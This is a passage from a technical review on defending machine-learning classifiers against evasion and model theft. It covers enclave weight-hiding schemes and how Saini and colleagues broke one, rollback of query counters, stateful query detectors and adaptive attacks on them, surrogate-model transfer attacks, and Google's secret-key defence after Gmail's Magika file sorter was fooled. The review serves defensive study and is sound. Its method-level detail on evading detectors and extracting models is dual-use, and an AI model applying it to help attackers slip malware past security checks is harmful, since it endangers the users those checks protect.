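Saini and colleagues found a flaw that doesn't depend on a public model. Some schemes disguise both the weights and the data that passes between layers. Before sending a layer's input $a$ to the graphics processor, the TEE adds random noise $m$ and shuffles the result. Afterwards it has to subtract the noise's effect, $mW$. Computing $mW$ for fresh noise requires the large multiplication that the scheme was meant to spare the TEE. On Llama-3 8B, fresh noise delayed the first word of an answer by 187 seconds.

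A faster method is to prepare a few noise vectors $n_1,\dots,n_K$ in advance, along with their effects $n_1W,\dots,n_KW$. For each query the TEE mixes them in new random proportions:

$$m=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i n_i,\qquad mW=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\,(n_iW).$$

With this shortcut, the first word arrived after 3.6 seconds. The protected memory per layer also fell from about 224 MB to 0.7 MB when $K$ was 10.

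The mixed noise looks random but always stays within the same $K$ directions. An attacker who controls the device can feed the TEE an input of all zeros, so that the reply contains only shuffled noise. After slightly more than $K$ replies, they know every direction the noise can take and can filter it out. They then send an input with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, remove the noise and see where the shuffle moved the 1. Repeating this for each position reveals the whole secret shuffle.

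Saini and colleagues simulated this attack on a system modelled on TransLinkGuard. Recovering one layer's secret shuffle took 14,346 queries and 6.2 minutes for Llama-3 8B, and 100.7 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. Doing this for every layer gave them an exact copy of the protected model. The copy scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original, and ran 13 times faster because it no longer needed the TEE.

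Using more noise vectors only made the attack take proportionally longer. Choosing a random subset of them for each query didn't stop it either.

The attacker has to replace the values that pass between layers, and a TEE that checked the graphics processor's work might detect this. SOTER and TSQP, another disguise scheme, check the work by mixing test inputs with known answers into the real data. However, these test inputs can also come from a small prepared set, and Saini and colleagues used the same weakness to tell them apart from real data. An attacker can then answer the tests correctly and change everything else.

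Wang, Guan and colleagues say in *SLIM* that existing disguises are either slow or insecure. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 support that view. A developer who wants to hide weights from a device's owner is safer running the whole model inside a TEE, if the device can run it there.

### Attacks on the hardware itself

Nearly all the studies above assume that the TEE works perfectly. In practice, it hides the contents of memory better than the physical effects of a computation. A side-channel attack uses measurements of those effects, such as how long each step takes, how much power the chip draws or which parts of memory the program uses.

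A neural network runs its layers in a fixed order, and a large layer takes longer and moves more data than a small one. Someone who records the processor's power use can therefore look for a pattern that shows the number of layers and their rough sizes. Other attacks use the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that several programs share. The attacker times their own requests to the cache to work out which data another program has used.

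These measurements often reveal only a model's structure, but that can be enough to identify the public model the company started from. An evader can then use that public model as a surrogate.

Programmers can reduce these leaks. Hanzlik and colleagues recommend writing enclave code so that neither the order of its steps nor its use of memory depends on secret data. Wang and colleagues mention methods that randomise where the program keeps its data. But Hanzlik and colleagues warn against using the generation of SGX on which they built MLCapsule, because other researchers had found devastating attacks on it.

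Intel doesn't claim that SGX can withstand physical attacks such as power analysis. In 2025 researchers demonstrated physical attacks, including TEE.fail and Battering RAM, on server enclaves. Those results don't show whether the TEEs in phones have the same weaknesses.

Physical attacks take skill and equipment, but an evader is better placed to carry them out than most attackers because they own the device, can open it and can take as long as they need.

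### Counting queries inside the enclave

Even a perfect enclave has to answer its owner's queries, and the provider doesn't see them. An evader has only black-box access, but can run as many trials as they like unless the enclave itself limits the number.

An enclave can limit what an attacker learns from each trial. Zhang and colleagues found that all 24 popular Android apps they examined showed users only the model's final label. But an attacker who instruments an ordinary app can still read the scores behind that label from memory. If the model runs in an enclave that returns only the label, the attacker can't use the scores to tell which edits help.

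MLCapsule also limits the number of queries. The provider sets the limit when it first sends the weights, and the enclave stores a counter with them. When the customer reaches the limit, the enclave returns an error. Starting a new enclave would not get around the limit, because the provider sends the weights to each customer only once and the new enclave would have no model to run.

An attacker can get around the counter if the enclave can't tell old data from new. The app keeps the sealed counter on the customer's disk. The customer can't read or edit the file, but can copy it before making any queries, use up the limit and put the old copy back. The enclave then restarts the count. Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge that SGX doesn't prevent this, which is called a rollback attack. They point to hardware counters that can't go backwards, and to software that spreads the record across several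 machines.

Hanzlik and colleagues designed the counter so that providers could charge for queries, and a limit that works for billing may be far too high to prevent evasion. They cite Google's image-recognition service, which charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries. At that price, an evader would pay only $1.50 for the 1,000 queries that NIST gives as a typical upper limit for black-box attacks. A much lower limit would cause problems for honest customers, since an antivirus product may scan thousands of files on a single computer.

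The enclave could instead refuse queries that look like part of an attack. Hanzlik and colleagues added a small classifier that blocks queries designed to reveal how a model was built. In their test, it caught all 500 attack queries, blocked none of the 500 normal ones, and added less than a millisecond to each query. But those attack queries looked quite unlike normal images, and the researchers expect an attacker who disguised them to be much harder to detect. An evader's queries are usually real files or pictures with small changes, so they are harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

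## Keeping the model on a server

A server-side model runs on the provider's machines. The user's device sends it a file, a picture or a summary of either, and gets back only a verdict. An attacker who examines the device finds no weights to decrypt, copy from memory or match against a public model. The provider also sees every query, which it can't do when the model runs in an enclave on the customer's computer.

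### What the provider gains by seeing each trial

Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 trials to find an input that evades the model. On a local copy as fast as Apple's text-message classifiers, the trials would take between two and nine minutes. If a server allows each account 100 queries a day, they would take 100 days with one account. By then the provider may have retrained the model several times.

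An attacker can shorten the wait by opening more accounts. If $N$ is the number of trials, $r$ the daily limit per account and $m$ the number of accounts, the attack takes this many days:

$$T=\frac{N}{m\,r}.$$

An attacker with 50 accounts can cut the 100 days to two. A rate limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the provider controls who can open an account. A free web service that asks only for an email address has little control over this.

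Commercial services also tend to set generous query limits. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, report that Google's image-recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. An attacker could send 10,000 queries in less than six minutes, for $15 at the service's prices. Moving a model to a server hides its weights, but it barely slows an attacker's queries unless the provider sets tighter limits or inspects them.

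The provider can also delay its answers. A short delay hardly bothers someone who scans one file, but it slows an attacker whose next trial depends on the last answer. If the provider keeps records of submitted files, it can search them for earlier versions of any new malware that gets past the detector and see which account sent them.

### Three ways to divide the work

The three designs that Kaspersky compares for malware detectors also differ in what the provider learns from each trial.

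| Design | What an attacker can extract from the software | What the provider receives in each trial |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the device | The model and the code that summarises files | Nothing, unless the product sends reports |
| Summary on the device, verdict on the server | The code that summarises files | A summary of the file |
| Whole file judged on the server | Neither | The file itself |

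Kaspersky's attack on a model like its own shows how risky the first design is. Its researchers, who had full knowledge of the weights, modified malicious files that a neural network had previously detected, and about 89% of them then evaded it. When the researchers added only text strings, 80% did.

Under the second design, an attacker can still learn from the code that the server looks at text strings. Kaspersky's success with surrogate models suggests that hiding only the weights may not help much.

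### How Microsoft divides the work

Microsoft's antivirus product, Defender, combines the three designs. At the Black Hat security conference in 2018, Parikh, Stewart and Treit of Microsoft compared Defender's local models with those on its servers. The local models work offline, but attackers can test file after file against them without Microsoft noticing. Attackers can't test files privately against the server models, which also put little load on the customer's computer.

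On the servers, Microsoft ran many models that differed in their features, training data and learning methods. One used about 10,000 properties of a program file, while another used more than six million features of how programs behave. A further model, called a stacked ensemble, took the scores of the others as its input. In a simple version, if $p_i$ is the score from model $i$ and $w_i$ is a learned weight, the final score is

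$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i p_i)}},$$

where $b$ is a learned constant. In one example from the talk, three models gave a file scores between 0.06 and 0.08 and a fourth gave it 0.99. An ensemble scored it 0.91, and Defender classified it as malware. An attacker who had fooled only the first three would have failed.

Parikh and colleagues corrupted the output of one model in the ensemble for a growing share of files and concluded that the ensemble withstood this at a false alarm rate of 1%. They also added up to ten models that gave random scores. With ten, the detection rate fell only from 96.2% to 95.8%, and the false alarm rate rose from 0.87% to 0.91%.

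These tests are weaker evidence about evasion than about faulty models. An evader changes the file rather than a model's output, and one change can lower several scores at once if the models use related features.

Attackers can also manipulate a server that learns from the data devices send it. Parikh and colleagues describe attackers who sent Microsoft fake traffic to quickly build a good reputation for a digital certificate, which identifies a program's publisher. Microsoft responded by filtering the fake traffic out of its training data and adding models that used other features.

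Defender still checks files on the device first. According to Microsoft's current documentation, when Defender finds an unknown threat, it sends the server either data about the file or the file itself. Microsoft (2017) said that server checks were relatively rare and returned an answer within milliseconds, and that the server requested the whole file even less often. The "block at first sight" feature can briefly stop a file from opening until the verdict arrives.

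Customers can turn off the server check, which leaves only the local models and similar functions. They can also refuse to send files, but the server then has only data about each file, and "block at first sight" stops working. An attacker can use the same settings on a test machine to practise on the local models in private. The server models will still check the attacker's file when it reaches a victim's computer, but only if the victim's copy of Defender rates it suspicious enough to query the server.

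### Recognising an attack from its queries

Microsoft's servers received about 2.3 billion queries a day in 2018. An attacker's 10,000 trials would have made up about 0.0004% of one day's total, so the provider needs an automatic way to find them.

Most black-box attacks have a recognisable pattern. The attacker starts from one input and makes many small changes to it, so the server receives a long series of near-copies. Honest users rarely send so many. A detector that uses this pattern, known as a stateful defence because it remembers past queries, works in four steps:

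1. The server reduces each query to a short fingerprint and stores it.
2. It compares the fingerprint of each new query with the stored ones.
3. If the new query is too close to earlier ones, it flags an attack.
4. It then rejects the query, bans the account or returns a misleading answer.

Chen and colleagues built an early version for pictures. They trained a neural network $E$ to turn each picture into 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers even if someone has rotated or brightened one of them. For a new query $q$, the detector finds the 50 closest earlier queries from the same account, $n_1,\dots,n_{50}$, and flags an attack if their average distance is below a threshold $\tau$:

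$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\lVert E(q)-E(n_i)\rVert<\tau.$$

They set $\tau$ so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary training pictures. The attacker lost an account with each flag. One standard attack needed an average of 14,720 queries to find an adversarial example and triggered 288 flags. Another needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both attacks triggered one flag for every 51 queries, the highest rate this design allows, because the detector must store 50 queries before it can flag the next one.

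The researchers then tried to evade their own detector by transforming each query so that it looked different but kept the same label. The most effective version, which used a second neural network to make the transformations, succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 flags per adversarial example.

They also calculated what an attacker would need to stay undetected with a single account. If the server stores queries for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait 100 hours before each of the 97 queries that would trigger a flag, which takes more than a year. If it stores the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending 10,000 unrelated pictures each time. At Google's prices, this raises the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to about $1,500. Storing 100 hours of fingerprints would cost the defender about 14 cents a month, even for a customer who constantly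 sends queries at the maximum rate.

These calculations assume that accounts are hard to get. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed that they are easy to get and compared each query with those from all accounts. Their detector rounds the pixel values, cuts the picture into short overlapping strips of pixels, and hashes each strip. It keeps a small set of these hashes as the picture's fingerprint. A slightly altered picture still shares most of its hashes with the original, and looking up a hash takes about the same time however many the server has stored.

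Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries. When the server rejected every flagged query and the attacker kept querying, no attack succeeded. Against Chen and colleagues' detector, attackers who kept querying succeeded 78% to 100% of the time, partly because the detector clears its memory after each flag.

### Detecting trials against a malware model

Detectors designed for images are hard to apply to malware. Many malware models receive a list of features that are either present or absent, such as calls to particular system functions. An attacker copies features from harmless programs into the malware, often many at a time, so two successive trials can look quite different.

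Rashid and Such (2023) tested earlier stateful defences on such models and found that attackers still evaded detection more than 60% of the time in most cases. Their own detector, MalProtect, combines several signs of an attack. It measures how few features differ between a new query and an earlier one, and how many they share, since malware has to keep the features that make it work. It also checks whether a query has an unusual number of features. It then uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary programs rebuilds unusual ones badly, and poor reconstruction was the most informative sign.

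MalProtect detected attacks after two to seven queries. It reduced the evasion rate from more than 70% on average to at most about 18%, or about 20% for attackers who had the model's training data. When it detects an attack, it returns "malware", which looks to the attacker like another failed attempt rather than a rejection.

An attacker who knew exactly how MalProtect worked did hardly any better. But Rashid and Such designed that attack themselves, and they altered lists of features without building programs with the altered features.

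MalProtect may also be hard to use on a large service. It stored 10,000 queries, and checking a new query against all of them took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds at worst. At Defender's 2018 volume, 10,000 queries arrive in less than half a second. Storing a full day of queries would make the history 230,000 times as long, and the checking time grows in proportion. A large provider would have to divide the history, for instance by customer or by type of file, and an attacker with many accounts could then spread trials across the parts.

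### Attacks that adapt to the detector

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) shows that each rejection or ban by a stateful defence reveals to the attacker that a query was too similar to an earlier one. The paper's method, OARS, uses this information to make later queries just different enough to avoid detection. It raised attack success rates from close to 0% to almost 100% against four defences, including Blacklight, although some combinations of attack and image dataset did much worse.

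At typical prices, the extra queries usually cost less than a dollar per adversarial example, and about $18 in the most expensive case.

Attackers didn't need OARS to get past Chen and colleagues' detector. Newer attacks use far fewer queries, so attackers could switch accounts after each ban. All six attacks that Feng and colleagues tried needed fewer than 25 accounts on average. One of them, which used only the model's predicted label and aimed for any wrong answer, needed 146 queries and three accounts.

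A provider can make its detector stricter, but this flags more honest users. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold, its false alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. On a service with 2.3 billion queries a day, those rates would produce 4.6 million and almost 21 million false alarms a day. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rates of a broad class of these defences, so better tuning can't remove the trade-off entirely.

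Several newer detectors do better against OARS. The detector in *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) cut the average success rate of OARS attacks to about 4%, roughly a twentieth of the rate against Blacklight and PIHA, a similar detector. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports that its detector caught OARS attacks after three queries on average and that none succeeded.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) addresses false alarms in detectors like Blacklight, which can mistake a security camera's thousands of nearly identical pictures for an attack. The model's scores for those pictures show no particular trend, but during an attack the scores drift, because the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. The paper's detector first looks for similar queries, using secret random numbers in its fingerprints so that attackers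 can't easily learn what counts as similar. It then tests whether the scores depend on one another over time. The provider can run this test even if it shows users only the label.

On a set of larger pictures, this detector caught nearly all attack queries, with an average false alarm rate of 6% compared with 42% for Blacklight. OARS found no adversarial example within 50,000 queries. The 42% is a poor guide to ordinary use, because 2,000 of the roughly 7,000 harmless pictures in the test were camera stills. With different settings, Blacklight avoided these false alarms but caught only 54% of the attack queries.

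Lee and colleagues' detector needs at least 15 similar queries before it can test for a trend, and it took 20 to 45 on average to identify an attack. Some attacks finish sooner, and *Query Provenance Analysis* found that most of the attacks its method missed had succeeded within ten queries. New attacks also keep appearing, including one in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) that uses only the model's output labels and that Blacklight never detected.

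These detectors can recognise only attackers who send near-copies. Chen and colleagues point out that their picture classifier was 92% accurate, so someone who wanted any misclassified picture would find one after trying about 13 different pictures. A criminal with a large stock of phishing pages could do something similar. The detectors also can't detect work on a surrogate, since an attacker may send the real model only the finished input.

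### What a server costs

Moving a model to a server gives up the four benefits that *SODA* (Atrey, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) lists as companies' reasons for putting models on users' devices. A model on the device answers faster, keeps private data there, works without a connection, and lowers the company's computing costs.

How much this matters depends on the use. An email provider already has the messages on its servers, so it can run its spam filter there without collecting anything new or making users wait. A social network can check uploaded pictures in the same way.

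An app that detects lane markings for a driver can't wait for a slow connection or stop working in a tunnel. Security software on an isolated factory network may have no server it can reach. Google's nude-image detector checks pictures in private conversations, and many users would object to uploading those. A provider that looks for attacks also has to keep a record of queries, although Chen and colleagues' encoding avoids storing the pictures themselves.

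Keeping the model on a server can be too expensive for a free app. If a million users each sent ten pictures a day, the developer would pay $15,000 a day at Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 pictures. A developer with its own servers would pay less, but a local model would cost it almost nothing per use.

A developer who can't accept these drawbacks might keep the model on the device and try to detect attacks there. Atrey and colleagues built a system that recognised misuse of a local model with 89% accuracy in fewer than 50 queries. They assumed that the attacker can't read the memory of a running program. An attacker who can instrument the app can read that memory, and could look for a way to switch off the detector or erase its record of earlier queries.

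### Small local models with a hidden model behind them

Chrome and Defender both use a fast local model to handle most inputs and a larger hidden model to judge the rest. This avoids most of the delay, cost and sharing of private data that would come with sending every input to a server. How well this design resists offline evasion depends on which model can declare an input harmless.

Suppose the local model clears a malicious file with probability $a$ and sends it to the server otherwise. If the server wrongly clears a file it receives with probability $b$, the file gets through with probability

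$$a+(1-a)\,b.$$

With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.05$, that is 14.5%. An attacker who practises on a local copy can raise $a$ to, say, 0.95, and the file then gets through more than 95% of the time. Improving the server model would hardly help, because the file rarely reaches it. Chrome's phishing filter has had this weakness since 2016.

The provider can close the gap by letting the local model block files but not clear them. Every file that the local model doesn't block then goes to the server, so an attacker has to fool the hidden model there too. If a file passes the local model but the server model blocks it, the provider can also treat that as a possible sign that an attacker practiced on a local copy. However, nearly all files are harmless, so nearly all would need a server check.

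For programs, a list of known files can remove most of that work. Millions of computers hold copies of the same software, and a device can recognise these files by their hashes, so the server doesn't have to analyse them again. If an attacker alters a malicious file, its hash changes and the file has to go to the server. A list doesn't help with photos or messages, because almost every one is new.

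The provider also has to decide what happens when the server can't be reached. If the product blocks every unknown file, people without a connection can't open new programs. If it falls back on the local model, a file that an attacker has tested only against that model will get through on any offline computer.

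## Attacks that work without the hidden weights

An attacker who can't get a model's weights can still practise on a surrogate and send only the finished input to the real model.

An attacker can get a surrogate in three main ways. If the target is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the attacker can download the public model. If the attacker can submit inputs to the target, they can record its answers and train a model to reproduce them. And if another product contains the same model with weaker protection, the attacker can copy it from there.

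### Why an attack on one model works on another

Models learn whatever patterns help them predict the right answer, including some that people don't notice and that a small change to the input can reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that these brittle patterns come from the data. Two models trained on similar data therefore tend to learn many of the same ones, and an input that exploits a shared pattern fools both.

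*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compares models by the angle between their gradients. A short calculation shows why the angle matters. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's scores for the wrong answer, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. If the attacker moves the input a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction of $g_s$, the target's score changes by about

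$$\varepsilon\,\lVert g_t\rVert\cos\theta.$$

If both gradients point the same way, $\cos\theta$ is 1 and the surrogate is as useful as the target. If $\cos\theta$ is 0.3, the target's score moves only 30% as far, and the attacker needs a change about three times as large. The length of $g_t$ also matters, because a target that reacts strongly to small changes is easier to fool with any surrogate. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, surrogates with more closely aligned gradients produced changes more like those an attacker would compute on the target.

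Some changes fool the surrogate only because of a quirk in that model. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) cites evidence that changes that fail to transfer often rely on a sharp peak in the surrogate's error that the target lacks. Attackers can reduce this problem by training several surrogates and looking for a change that fools all of them, since quirks vary more between models than the shared patterns do.

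But adversarial examples don't always transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a task where they fail to transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one, even though attackers can fool each model directly.

### Starting from the public base model

Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, measured how much it helps an attacker to know which public model a company started from. They extracted 267 TensorFlow Lite models from Android apps. Of these, 182 were identical copies from a Google toolkit. Of the other 85 models, 43 shared at least 80% of their structure with a model on TensorFlow Hub, Google's public library of trained models.

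The researchers attacked ten of the 43 models, using 11 attack methods and ten pictures per model. Pictures prepared on the right public model fooled the app's model 23% of the time on average, compared with 7% for pictures prepared on a randomly chosen public model. The 7% may be too high, because two of the ten models account for most of it. Their error rates hardly varied from one attack method to another, so they may have misjudged those pictures even without an attack.

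The attack worked best on models that had changed least from their public base models. It succeeded 45% and 57% of the time on the two closest models, which were more than 96% similar to their bases.

Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, did better by fine-tuning the public model before attacking it. Their method has four steps:

1. Compare the layers of the app's model with those of public models to find its base.
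2. Check which layers still have exactly the public weights. This shows how the developer fine-tuned the model. For example, a developer who keeps 154 of a model's 156 layers unchanged leaves a 98.7% match.
3. Collect pictures of the thing to disguise and of one other category, keep those that the app classifies correctly, and fine-tune the public model in the same way to tell the two categories apart.
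4. Use an ordinary white-box attack on this surrogate.

The app's answers help in step 3. They also show which category the app most often confuses with the first, and choosing that category makes the attack stronger. The table shows how often the altered pictures fooled five test models the researchers built, with 50 pictures per model.

| Target | Public model used as it is | Fine-tuned surrogate |
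|---|---|---|
| Flowers, MobileNetV2 base | 14% | 44% |
| Flowers, InceptionV3 base | 4% | 22% |
| Flowers, ResNet50V2 base | 6% | 20% |
| Traffic signs, MobileNetV2 base | 34% | 78% |
| Everyday objects, MobileNetV2 base | 6% | 24% |

Huang and Chen then searched 63,112 apps from Google Play, found 53 that used fine-tuned public models, and successfully attacked 38 of them (72%). They counted an attack as successful if the altered pictures fooled the app without looking altered to people, but gave no minimum success rate. In the three apps they describe in detail, the attack fooled a skin-cancer detector on 94% of pictures, a traffic-sign reader on 76% and a banknote reader on 56%. Attacks on the other 15 apps failed because lists of category names were missing or because there were too few pictures for rare tasks, such as recognising prostate cancer.

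These attacks needed a readable model file to identify the base. Huang and Chen suggest hiding layer names and encrypting the list of categories. The 2021 results suggest that hiding the base offers some protection, since attackers who chose one at random did much worse. But an attacker can do better than a random guess, because 24 of the 56 fine-tuned models in the 53 apps came from the first two versions of MobileNet, a family of small image models.

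A developer could also combine the votes of several models built on different public bases, so that an attacker who identifies one base doesn't automatically fool the rest.

### Learning from recorded answers

In 2019, two security researchers copied a commercial email filter without getting its model file. Proofpoint's email protection wrote its scores into each email's headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Pearce and Landers (2019), who called the attack Proof Pudding, published the scored emails they had collected and the code for training a copy on them in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, they used what they learned from the copy to write malicious emails that the live system scored favourably. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) lists the flaw as affecting versions up to 8 September 2019.

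Exact scores make copying a filter much easier. In a simplified filter that adds up a value for each word, an attacker can find a word's value by subtracting the scores of two emails that are identical except for that word.

An attacker who copies a model may still not know how to get past the whole product. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) says that customers commonly use the copied spam engine with another scoring service. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), Raff, Benaroch and Farris consider the risk low because the researchers hadn't attacked the product's other parts. None of these accounts reports how many malicious emails would have reached an inbox.

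Removing the scores slows copying but doesn't prevent it. In the Kaspersky trial, as Eykholt and colleagues describe it, the attacker trained the surrogate using only the detector's verdicts on harmless and malicious files. Someone who collects training data this way can send varied, ordinary files, so query detectors may miss them.

### Gmail's file sorter and its public twin

Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive for Gmail. Gmail first looks for signs of known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type. One of the tools it uses to identify types is Magika, a neural network that Google also publishes, weights included, as free software. Magika reads 512 bytes from each of the start, middle and end of a file and assigns the file one of 113 types.

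Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, realised that an attacker might get a malicious PDF past Gmail without fooling its PDF scanner. If Magika, the model that identifies file types, mistakes the PDF for another type, Gmail sends it to the wrong scanner. The researchers, all then at Google or Google DeepMind, had permission from the Gmail team and sent test files only to themselves.

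The attackers had Magika's public weights and guessed that Gmail ran the same version. The files they sent through Gmail supported the guess, and the production model did have identical weights. Anyone who downloaded Magika therefore had white-box access to a model on Google's servers.

The researchers used gradients to find the bytes that most affected Magika's answer, tried replacements, kept the best one and repeated. When they ignored whether a file would still open, changing five bytes fooled Magika on 90% of files. They then changed only bytes that don't affect how a file works, such as those in comments, in seven common formats including PDF, Word and ZIP. Changing 13 of these bytes fooled Magika on 90% of files, and larger changes eventually fooled it every time.

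The 90% is the share of files that Magika misidentified, not the share of malware that would reach an inbox. Nasr and colleagues tested the whole route to an inbox with one malicious PDF, which they chose because popular antivirus scanners didn't detect it. Gmail also uses file names and older type checks to choose a scanner, so the researchers had to get past those too. Gmail delivered the PDF to their second account, but without its usual file extension, which could make a victim less likely to open it.

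### How Google changed the production model

The researchers next looked for ways to make the production model different enough from the public one that attacks wouldn't transfer. They assumed the attacker knew the model's design and training method and could collect similar files and train surrogates. They trained their own surrogates on data from a collection of 20 million files.

| How the production model differs | Attack prepared on one surrogate | Attack prepared on many surrogates |
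|---|---|---|
| Trained again from a different random start | 35% success with 10 changed bytes | Nearly as good as attacking the target directly |
| Different network structure | Less successful | More successful, but not reliable |
| Reads slightly different parts of the file | Much less successful | Over 90% success |
| Gradients point away from the public model's | Less successful | Success rises again |
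| Scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key | Not reported separately | 20% success with 50 changed bytes |

The researchers fine-tuned the public model and left the private one unchanged so that their gradients would differ. An attacker could respond by fine-tuning more surrogates in the same way. When the defender kept secret which parts of a file the model read, an attacker could also send probe files to the real model to narrow down the possibilities, then train surrogates to match.

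Training the private model on altered files didn't solve the problem either. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when the researchers trained the model to handle 10 changed bytes, and to below 90% for 15. Attackers who changed more bytes than the model was trained to handle still succeeded almost every time.

The secret key worked best. The production model computes

$$f_K(x)=g\bigl(A_K(x)\bigr),$$

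where $x$ is the 1,536 bytes from the file, $A_K$ scrambles them with the key $K$, and $g$ is a neural network trained on scrambled files. $A_K$ splits the bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and applies one round of AES, the cipher that Apple and Samsung use to encrypt model files. A standard AES round substitutes each byte, rearranges the block, mixes the bytes in groups of four and combines the result with the key. A change to one byte of the file therefore becomes a change to four of the bytes that $g$ reads.

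An attacker who doesn't know $K$ has to train surrogates with other keys. The same edit to a file then affects each surrogate and the real model differently, so an edit that fools the surrogates is much less likely to fool the target. In the experiment, the attacker had 512 surrogates with different keys and random starts, and looked for edits that fooled all of them. These edits fooled the protected model only 20% of the time, even with 50 changed bytes.

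Full AES encryption uses at least ten rounds and makes data look random, which would leave the network almost nothing to learn from. Accuracy fell sharply as the researchers added rounds, but one round preserved enough of the patterns that distinguish file types. One-round encryption added less than a microsecond per file, and Google put it into Gmail's production system. The researchers warn that it may not suit harder tasks, where the patterns are subtler.

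The limit of 50 bytes makes the defence look stronger than it is. Most common binary formats can hold more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of the file, and a malware author has little reason to use only 50. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and found that even random changes mislead the protected model if there are enough of them. An attacker who queries the real model also does better than one who relies on transfer.

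### The dispute over secrecy

Many researchers think a defence should still work after attackers learn how it works. Their best argument is that attackers eventually learn hidden logic, and the defender may not know when this happens. Eykholt and colleagues trace the current standard in evasion research to Athalye and co-authors, who showed that many published defences only made gradients hard to compute. Attackers who understood those defences got around them with little effort. Athalye and co-authors concluded that researchers shouldn't artificially limit an attacker's computing power when they test a defence.

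Most of the Gmail results support this view. A new random start, a different structure and hidden reading positions all seemed to help against an attacker with one surrogate, but became much less effective when the attacker trained more surrogates. Google would have badly overestimated its protection if it had tested against only one surrogate.

The secret key is a better kind of secret. Cryptographers generally assume that an enemy knows the method but not the key, and Nasr and colleagues tested their defence on that assumption. The defence doesn't meet the stricter standard of working against someone who has everything, including the key and the weights. Google can keep both on its servers, but a company that used the same defence in a client-side model would have to ship the key to the attacker.

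Eykholt and colleagues argue that the stricter standard overstates what attackers can do, because it doesn't count any protection outside the model. Real providers can respond while an attack is under way. In the researchers' own test, two attacks always fooled an unmonitored image classifier, but succeeded only 7% and 13% of the time when a query detector could stop them. The argument is weaker for attacks developed on surrogate models, because the provider can't monitor trials on a model it doesn't run.

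Raff and colleagues add an argument about cost. Let $A$ be an ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy that a more robust model gives up. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The robust model then makes fewer errors only if

$$z<pA.$$

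With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, robustness is worth less than one percentage point of accuracy.

For Gmail's file sorter, training against attacks that change 10 bytes lowered accuracy by two points. By this formula, the training would be worthwhile only if attacks made up more than about 2% of files. If a successful attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold would fall to about 0.2%. The real thresholds are higher, because the robust model failed when attackers changed more bytes than it had been trained for. The secret key is easier to justify because it lowers accuracy much less.

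But Raff and colleagues also rely on a finding that attackers with partial knowledge succeed at most 33% of the time. The Gmail attack succeeded 35% of the time with one surrogate and far more often with many, so the success rate with a single surrogate is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do.

The two sides disagree less about models that ship in products. Raff and colleagues accept that robust machine learning was one of the few workable answers in the Cylance case, because anyone could buy the product and study it. They also expect attackers with enough time and resources to succeed eventually. For a server-side model, making attacks harder is a reasonable aim, provided the defender measures that difficulty against an attacker who knows the method. The Gmail defence forces attackers to gather data and train many models for a much lower chance of success. That may deter someone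 who wants to deliver one particular file, but a criminal who can send thousands of different files may accept a 20% success rate.

Secrecy also has a drawback for defenders, because it makes flaws harder for researchers to find. When Google published Magika, it gave attackers the weights, but it also let researchers study a real system and find a flaw that Google then fixed.

### Malware models that ignore harmless content

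Some protections still work when the attacker knows every weight. Attackers often disguise malware by adding material from harmless programs. Researchers did this against Cylance, and Kaspersky did it against a model like its own. A monotonic classifier protects against this because its suspicion score can never fall when a file gains a feature.

Microsoft began using monotonic classifiers on Defender's servers in late 2018, after researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed them for malware detection. Its first ones converted a weighted sum $L$ into a score with the same formula as Chrome's 2016 phishing filter, but allowed no negative weights:

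$$L=b+\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0.$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the file has feature $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ is the feature's weight, and $b$ is a constant. An ordinary model also allows negative weights, which lower the score when a file has features common in harmless software.

Suppose $b=-1$ and a malicious file has one suspicious feature with weight 3. Then $L=2$ and the score is 0.88. The attacker adds a trusted digital certificate, which has weight −4 in an ordinary model. This reduces $L$ to −2 and the score to 0.12. In a monotonic model, the certificate can't have a negative weight, so the score stays at 0.88 or rises. Nothing else the attacker adds can lower the score either, even if they can see the weights.

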